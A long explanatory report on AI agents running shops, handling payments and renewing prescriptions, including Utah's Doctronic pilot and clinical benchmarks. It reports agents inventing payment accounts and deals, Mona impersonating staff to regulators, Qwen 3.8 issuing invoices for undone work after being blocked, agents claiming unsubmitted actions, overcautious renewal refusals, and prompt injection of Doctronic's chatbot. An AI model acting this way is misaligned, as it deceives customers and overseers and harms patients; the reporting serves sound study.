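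The two failures have different causes. The manipulated ranking shows a gap in AP2's guarantees, since any system that signs the agent's choice will also sign a bad one. The leak looks more like a flaw in this system, which relied on a language model to select whose data to fetch. An ordinary login check in the credentials provider would have blocked the request regardless of what the attacker wrote.

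Payment systems have so far avoided this sort of problem because they are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, points out that fraud controls and legal certainty depend on this predictability. A language model can produce two different carts from the same request. AP2 makes the payment predictable again from the moment of signing, but it can't make the shopping before that predictable.

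### The banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint report on shopping agents (Tuoi Tre News, *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). The six banks support the technology and say their customers are enthusiastic, but warn that it is advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Their worries include agents that ask customers for card details and type them straight into websites, and agents that steer customers to payment methods with weaker protection. They also say that customers don't know whom to turn to when something goes wrong.

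The banks want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a purchase and to be more open about how agents make decisions. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), they also want an auditable record of each transaction, covering what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave the agent, and what happened before and after payment. Signed mandates could supply much of this, since they record the request and the approval. To show whether the agent chose honestly, the record would also have to include the pages it read and the products it rejected.

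The banks have a commercial reason to want a say in the rules. Daniela Hawkins of the consultancy Capco says in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* that people who manage their money through an AI agent may stop opening their bank's app. But the tests above support the banks' concern about whether agents act in their users' interests.

No payment or AI company seems to have replied to the report directly, but some already had products that address parts of it. Five days before the warning, Adams (2026) reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard had released tools for managing the risks of agents. The two were also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, whose name resembles that of banks' existing "know your customer" checks. American Express has said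 it will cover errors made by agents that use its system. Muse's one-time cards and the tokens in OpenAI's wallet address the complaint about card details by keeping a customer's real card number off shopping sites, but they don't make the agent's choices more transparent.

Customers are connecting agents to their accounts without waiting for standards. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unvetted agents were accessing US bank accounts and that banks including Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo were hurrying to contain the risk. In November, JPMorgan Chase began blocking purchases by agents whose users had simply given them their credit card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

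## What goes wrong when an agent runs the shop?

An agent that runs a shop can make bad decisions even when nobody attacks it. In experiments since 2025, agents have sold goods below cost, ordered stock their shop couldn't use and made agreements they had no authority to make. Newer models and better tools have reduced some of these errors, but most of the real businesses that researchers have let agents run still lose money.

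### Project Vend's first month

In March and April 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge and a tablet for checking out. The agent, which Anthropic named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shop.

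The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that Claudius let staff talk it into discounts and free items, and turned down $100 for a product worth $15. For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. An ordinary checkout can't make this mistake because its account number is a fixed setting and isn't generated anew for each customer.

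On 31 March Claudius made up a business deal with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. It then claimed to have signed contracts in person at the Simpsons' home address and told customers it would wear a navy blazer to deliver their orders. Anthropic blamed most of the commercial failures on a lack of tools and support.

### What changed in phase two

By December 2025, loss-making weeks had become rare. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's report on phase two, says that Claudius had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and was running machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It also had new tools:

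- a stock list that always showed what the shop had paid for each item
- a browser for comparing suppliers' prices and delivery times
- a database of customers and orders
- payment links, so that customers could pay before Claudius ordered anything.

Anthropic also required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, and considers this one of its most effective changes. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but both became more realistic.

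It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions over the same period. The employees who shopped there also grew tired of pressing for discounts. Running the old model with the new tools would have been a cleaner test.

### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on financial requests. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gave up the full revenue from a sale. Anthropic concedes that the shop may have made money despite Cash's management.

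Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of the same blind spots. A second check helps most when the checker makes different mistakes. Suppose the shopkeeper accepts 10% of bad offers, and the manager on its own would also accept 10%. If their errors are independent, only 1% of bad offers get past both, but if they make the same errors, all 10% do. Two agents with the same training are likely to be closer to the second case, even if one is told to be strict.

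Neither agent noticed that a proposed onion contract was illegal. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it fell, the engineer would pay the shop. Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

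Claudius made other mistakes on its own. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. During a vote on the manager's name, somebody claimed without evidence that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. It eventually announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic had to step in.

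The earlier testers were colleagues having fun, so Anthropic also let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the phase one and phase two set-ups. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that people there soon manipulated the agent too. The newspaper reported that the agent lost hundreds of dollars and gave away a PlayStation. Reporters also forged board documents suspending the powers of Cash, the manager agent, and the agents accepted them. Adding a manager gave the reporters another agent to deceive, and the same kind of trick worked on it.

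### Andon Labs' shop and café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started with $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

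Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that just under $62,000 was left after about four months. The shop had taken about $25,000 from 800 products, but running the AI had cost about $26,000, or $32.50 per product sold, slightly more than the average price. Luna also charged $48 for a book whose original label, still visible underneath, gave the price as $25. It had planned to have no price labels, so that customers would have to phone it to ask, but the staff ignored this and labelled the goods.

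Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told the agent to look up its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Andon Labs employs all the staff itself and guarantees their pay, so their income doesn't depend on Luna's judgement.

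Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has a similar record. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in about a month the café made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. It also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

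The café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. New shops run by people often lose money too, and Andon Labs has no matching shop or café with a human manager, so it is hard to say how much of the losses the agents caused.

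### When both sides send an agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when agents represent both the buyer and the seller. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget, and Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained over Slack without consulting them. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees then exchanged the actual goods.

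The market that counted used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic ran three more copies at the same time, and in two of them each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which is a lot when the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

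People mostly didn't notice when they had a weaker agent. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. An ordinary customer would have even less chance of noticing, because they would see only one result, while these people could compare two.

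Better instructions might not help either, since telling an agent in Project Deal to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices. A shop whose agent is stronger than the customer's could charge a little more on every sale without deceiving anyone. Project Deal was a small, friendly market among colleagues who had volunteered, so the advantage could be much larger or smaller in a real shop.

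### Retailers' own assistants

Shopping assistants such as Walmart's Sparky deal with far more strangers than an agent that sells from an office fridge. In July 2026, Rein Security disclosed a five-stage chain of flaws in the shopping assistant of a major retailer, which it did not name. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026), the chain could let attackers bypass security controls. In such an attack, each flaw lets the attacker exploit the next, so flaws that look minor on their own can be serious together.

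Rein Security sells security products, so it benefits from such findings, and outsiders can't easily check a claim about an unnamed shop. Even so, a shop's assistant is a model connected to a lot of ordinary software, and a test that only sends the model hostile messages could miss flaws in the rest of the system.

Customer-service systems have also invented policies without being attacked. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the dispute went to a tribunal. In April 2025 the AI support agent for Cursor, a programming tool, told customers who kept getting logged out that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy, and some customers cancelled before the company corrected the mistake.

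Both systems only gave false replies. An agent that can also issue refunds or cancel orders could act on an invented policy straight away.

### What better models have fixed

Most of these failures happen because the agent lacks facts about the business, is too eager to please or has too many permissions. Better models have helped with some of these problems more than others.

*Missing business facts* are mostly a problem with the software around the model. Claudius sold at a loss partly because it couldn't easily see what the shop had paid, and a better stock list made such losses less likely. Andon Labs blames Mona's strange orders on its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent can no longer take it into account. Having the software show the agent a stock record before each order would help, whichever model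 it uses.

Newer models seem better at keeping a long task on track. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending machine, starting with $500. In results from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. But the simulation supplies much of the information a real shopkeeper has to find, and even a good model can't account for a cost or policy that nobody has given it.

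Anthropic suspects that *eagerness to please* comes from training models to be helpful, which leads them to treat customers as a kind friend would. Better instructions reduced Claudius's unwise discounts, but Sonnet 4.5 was still easy to fool. More recent models may instead be too suspicious. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test. It suspected that suppliers and customers were fake, placed only small orders and so missed out on wholesale prices. It finished 12th. We can infer little from this about how trusting Fable 5.2 would be in a real shop, where it might not suspect a test. A good shopkeeper would check doubtful claims, for example by counting the votes, instead of believing or distrusting everyone.

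A better model may misuse *excessive permissions* less often, but it still has them. Claudius never had access to a payment interface, so a person had to check each purchase. Mona could email the authorities, and in its first two weeks it impersonated two employees in messages to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with far looser limits. The company gave seven models $300 and an unlocked computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it used the payment service Stripe to send strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately.

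Andon Labs set stricter rules for a similar experiment, published on 5 December 2026. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five online businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 in starting capital per business. All 15 businesses lost money, and together they made 12 sales, according to the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, though three days is too short to judge a new business. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 per business on average, but sold nothing. The largest loss by any business was $503.

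## Is it safe to let an AI system renew prescriptions?

Nobody knows yet whether an AI system can safely renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Utah has come closest to finding out, but in the results published so far, a doctor checked every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The doctors usually agreed with the system, which is encouraging. But the programme is meant to eventually stop requiring these checks beforehand, and the results don't show how many mistakes would then reach patients.

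Utah announced its first pilot on 6 January 2026, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic offers a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with physicians. Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", which lets it suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time and observe the results. Michelle Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to its contract.

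### What the agreement allows

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. It lets Doctronic's AI renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the pilot, gives the price as $4 per renewal. A renewal works like this:

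1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service that meets a US government standard.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the verified identity.
3. Doctronic looks the prescription up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
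4. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.
6. An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. A pharmacist with doubts can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The identity service and Surescripts are useful safeguards because a patient can't change their records by typing something persuasive. Step 4 is weaker because it relies mostly on what the patient remembers and chooses to share.

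The agreement lists 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. Most of the listed drugs treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma, diabetes and depression. The list also includes a cough medicine, melatonin and vitamin E. A few drugs on the original list were much riskier, including blood thinners and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

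### How many renewals a physician checks first

The pilot's signed agreement requires a physician to check renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, whichever drugs they take. The state later changed this, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions, and the office's approval, before physicians can stop checking that group's renewals in advance. Some accounts of the pilot give the original threshold of 250 cases in total, while Dinsmore gives the later one of 250 for each class of drug.

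The change makes the test much stricter. Under the original rule, the system could have been allowed to renew antidepressants without supervision based on 250 patients taking blood pressure pills. Even so, 250 cases per group are too few to rule out rare but serious errors.

In phase two of the signed agreement, the AI sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every one afterwards. In phase three, physicians review only 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the agreement requires.

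Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the January launch. Its initial term ended in October 2026. Any extension requires a new decision by the office, and the FAQ doesn't list one.

### What the first five months showed

In May, the state published results for the first five months. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the state has since begun an independent review.

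Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and declined the rest. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

The 97% figure is generous because the second physician seems to have reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the rate of agreement with the AI but not lower it. Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician questioned nine, and the second physician also questioned three of those.

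Physicians would catch hardly any cases like those three in phase three. If the AI approved 1,000 renewals with the same error rate, neither physician would have accepted about 30 of them. Physicians checking a 10% sample would find about three of those 30, probably after the patients had collected their pills. Many of the 30 might be harmless, since a physician can want more information about a patient without thinking the drug is dangerous.

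When the AI declined to renew, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and called the AI "overly cautious" in the rest. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Too much caution usually means a delay for the patient, whereas a wrong approval can keep someone on a harmful drug. A system tuned to approve more will probably make more wrong approvals, and the 91% figure would no longer apply to the version in use.

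The figures have other limits:

- Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number of renewals. If physicians reviewed 100 recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% would run from about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 it would be 89% to 93%.
- The physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the reviewer might not know there had been one.
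- The physicians were checking a recommendation that the AI had already made. People tend to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, which is known as automation bias. Physicians who decided without seeing the AI's answer might have agreed with it less.
- Nobody compared these patients with similar patients who renewed through an ordinary clinic.

About three months into the pilot, Doctronic and the public had reported no serious safety incidents, according to a status update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had also rated none of the disagreements between its AI and physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". These results are for the AI and a physician together. Incidents also get reported only if someone notices the harm, and a patient who feels worse after staying on an outdated dose may not connect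 the two.

### A false rule in the conversation

In March 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's chatbot by giving it false text that resembled official regulatory guidance. The chatbot changed its medical advice to match and altered a drug dose in a note meant for a clinician.

This is direct prompt injection by the user. Most patients have no reason to deceive a system that renews their blood pressure pills, but someone seeking drugs to misuse or sell does. An honest patient could also paste in a false health warning they found online. The altered note is the more worrying result, because a clinician who would question a patient's claim about a dose may accept it as fact in a tidy medical summary.

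Mindgard appears to have tested Doctronic's general chatbot, not the renewal service in the pilot. The general service lets people discuss their symptoms and then see a physician by video, so a note to the physician would clearly be useful there. The state's agreement doesn't cover the general service. The two products may still share a model or instructions, so a weakness in one is a good reason to test the other.

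The state's status update mentions a "third-party red teaming report", presumably Mindgard's, that found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the pilot's safeguards greatly limit the chance of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

That answers part of the concern, because the renewal service has no authority to change a dose and the Surescripts check should expose a false one. But false text could affect the AI's judgement about whether a renewal is safe, for example by leading it to conclude that two drugs no longer interact. A limit on harm to typical users is also better evidence about accidents than about attacks. The agreement's benchmarks cover approval rates, agreement with physicians, escalations, speed and patient satisfaction, but none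 measures resistance to deliberate manipulation. The state now requires outside evaluators to vet new proposals clinically and technically.

### What the AI can't see

Even if the patient is honest, the AI may lack important facts. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug in March, but it doesn't reliably show that a blood test in April found failing kidneys or that a specialist stopped the drug in May. Those facts are in the patient's medical record, which Doctronic does not have to obtain.

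In its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's record. It argued that humans also renew many prescriptions without seeing the record. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and covering clinicians often work through queues of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission.

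The office acknowledged the weakness of this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. A text conversation provides neither an examination nor familiarity with the patient, and changes over time matter most when treating long-term conditions.

It nevertheless recommended a softer rule, under which Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and record the reason if they refuse. A strict requirement would shut out many people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. The office also thought the extra safety would be modest, because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring.

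The memo itself undermines that last argument. It describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and both are on the list. It also proposes new laboratory requirements for several others. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or clopidogrel, which prevents clots, would need current test results on file and regular physician visits, and would be asked about bleeding before each refill. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a recent blood test. The office also wanted flecainide removed from the list.

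Flecainide has since been removed, along with butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists these removals and the new 250-prescription rule as the changes to the contract. It doesn't list the blood-thinner safeguards, though Doctronic could have adopted them without amending the contract.

### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Their main argument was that a renewal is a clinical decision, because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. They warned that patients who miss these checks may stay on outdated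 treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that practising medical professionals had reviewed the design before launch, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also pointed out that the AI has to ask about the things the board listed. The board only advises the state, so it couldn't stop the pilot itself. The board and the state have since formed a joint working group.

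The refusal was a reasonable response to the immediate risk, since phase one adds an AI interview but leaves the decision to a physician. It doesn't answer the objection to the later phases. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, focused on those phases in a letter of 25 June. It argued that agreement rates alone can't establish safety, and opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence, including on whether the AI misses clinically significant problems and whether it treats some groups of patients worse than others. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also objected that human review would become occasional instead of continuous.

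Supporters say delay also harms people. An estimate in the state's memo links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary-care physicians in at least part of the county. A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI can handle an eligible request in minutes.

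Those totals greatly overstate what faster renewals could achieve. People also miss doses because they forget, dislike the side effects or can't pay. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes cost. In its three-month update, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about things like round-the-clock access and support for several languages.

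Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the AI with different kinds of human renewal. The board compares it with a physician who reassesses the patient each time, while the state compares it with a busy clinician approving a queue of requests. Both kinds of renewal happen, and the state concedes in its memo that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited. An AI that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than a busy clinician and still less safe than a careful physician. To test this, researchers would have to follow similar patients who renew in each way and compare their health outcomes.

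### Psychiatric drugs

Utah approved more pilots without waiting for such a comparison. In April, TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported the state's agreement with a second company, Legion Health. Its AI can renew certain psychiatric drugs that a patient already takes, such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (sedatives that can cause dependence).

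The AI must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Detection is difficult because a patient may hide suicidal thoughts or not recognise their own mania. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026), doubts that an AI could respond properly when a sudden event in a patient's life means a psychiatric drug needs adjusting.

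Legion has to meet a higher standard than Doctronic. Physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement with the state lists how often physicians agree with its AI as a benchmark, but sets no minimum. Doctronic's early results, 91% or 97% depending on how agreement is counted, would not meet Legion's standard. Yet Doctronic's drug list includes sertraline, fluoxetine and other antidepressants of the kind Legion renews, so the state is applying different standards to similar decisions.

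### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health won approval for an app that issues first prescriptions for acne to adults. The app offers only treatments applied to the skin and doesn't cover severe acne. Two other new pilots, one for renewals by August AI and one for pelvic floor exercises, had not begun by 8 October.

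The three prescribing pilots with published stages reduce physician review in the same order but at different speeds:

| Pilot | Physician approves before issue | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | first 250 patients | next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Doctronic, as amended | 250 prescriptions per medication group | not listed as changed | not listed as changed |
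| Legion Health | first 250 requests | next 1,000 requests | random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | first 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | sample each week |

Nolla's AI has the harder task, because it must diagnose the patient and not just confirm that an existing treatment is still suitable, but it has the shortest period of advance review. The state's reasoning is that it demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm, and wrongly prescribing an acne cream will usually do less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner.

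The design also limits what the AI can get wrong. Nolla says its system can only choose from preapproved treatments, based on photographs of the face and structured answers. If the software enforces that limit, someone who fooled the AI still couldn't make it invent a drug or a dose. The AI could still mistake another skin condition for acne and delay the right treatment. By Nolla's own figures, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

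Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, questions whether federal law allows the pilot, since a state can waive only its own rules. In its FAQ, the state promises that where a pilot includes diagnosis, a licensed clinician reviews the work "before it changes anyone's care", but for Nolla that holds only for the first 100 patients. After that, the app can issue a prescription before any physician has seen the case, and the daily review may come after the patient has started treatment.

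## How do clinical agents fail in controlled tests?

AI agents that work on medical records make many mistakes in tests, even when nobody attacks them. They often omit something the patient needed, which is harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong order. Attackers can cause further errors by planting a false statement in the record, and filters often miss the statement if it sounds like something a doctor would write.

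### Incomplete care

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks based on real cases in which a primary-care doctor asked a specialist for advice. In each task, the agent has to search the patient's record, decide what to do, place any orders and write up the plan. This takes 27 tool calls on average. The records come from real Stanford patients, with identifying details removed and some values altered.

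The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6%. Each task has 6.7 checkpoints on average, and missing one fails the whole task. If the checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would complete about 46% of the tasks.

Each model attempted every task three times. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on 28% of tasks and in at least one on 57%, so its results were mixed on about 29% of tasks. A hospital that tested the agent only once on one of those tasks could easily see it succeed and conclude that it is reliable.

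GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. They more often left out a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Both also wrote actions in their notes without placing the orders for them. A colleague who reads that a scan is planned may assume somebody has ordered it. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and newer models would probably complete more of these tasks.

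### How serious the errors are

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) comes closer to grading harm than PhysicianBench, which doesn't grade it. The benchmark has 195 tasks in a simulated emergency department. Of its 2,255 scoring criteria, 515 are safety-critical, such as not ordering a blood thinner for a patient whose aorta may be tearing. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5% of trials, and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%. On tasks with long workflows, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 1% of the time and GPT-5.4 never did.

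Not all of those failures would have hurt a patient, since some safety-critical criteria are procedural, such as explicitly acknowledging the US law on emergency treatment. However, the grading probably missed other failures. An AI model graded many of the criteria, and when Dent rechecked 44 of them with fixed rules, most disagreements arose because the AI grader had passed an agent by crediting it with tool calls it never made.

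*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems' medical advice rather than their actions, but measured harm more carefully. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases for the harm of taking a wrong one or omitting a right one. Depending on the AI system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

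Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no care. The share of omissions may also be too high, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it.

The advice also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Wu and colleagues made 1,000 variants of their cases by changing facts that specialists had judged irrelevant to the right treatment, and every model did worse on the variants. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of triage advice, similarly reports that strong models recommended unnecessary care, missed needed care and changed their advice when the patient's wording changed in clinically irrelevant ways.

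### Skipped checks

An agent can also reach the right result unsafely. For example, it might order potassium for a patient without checking the patient's potassium level. The order may happen to be right, but skipping that check could kill another patient.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested agents built on two openly available models in 1,260 attempts at short tasks on simulated records. The agents broke at least one safety rule in 25% of attempts. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and actions that the agent reported as done but never submitted.

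To find out which checks catch such errors, Ghafouri then took correct runs and inserted one known error into each, producing 416 faulty runs. The benchmark's grader caught 91% of them, but it passed all 38 runs in which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check, because it graded only the result of each run, which the deletion hadn't changed.

AI judges, models that read and rate another model's work, also couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones when they saw only the final answer, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs as faulty. They did much better when they also saw the agent's actions and what the record system had returned. A majority vote of six judges then caught 87% of the errors, a set of fixed rules caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%.

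Medical training did not guarantee a better judge. MedGemma, a model trained on medical data, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the five general-purpose judges missed none. False alarms would also be a problem. If 1% of an agent's runs contained an error, only about a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct, and staff tend to stop reading warnings when most are false.

### Do clinicians catch the errors?

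The evidence is limited, but it gives little reason to rely on human review alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the clinicians also saw a visual explanation of the AI's output. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

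A study in 16 Kenyan clinics is closer to ordinary practice. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), an AI system's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians did not reliably catch the remaining failures. A high success rate may even worsen automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the reviewer is.

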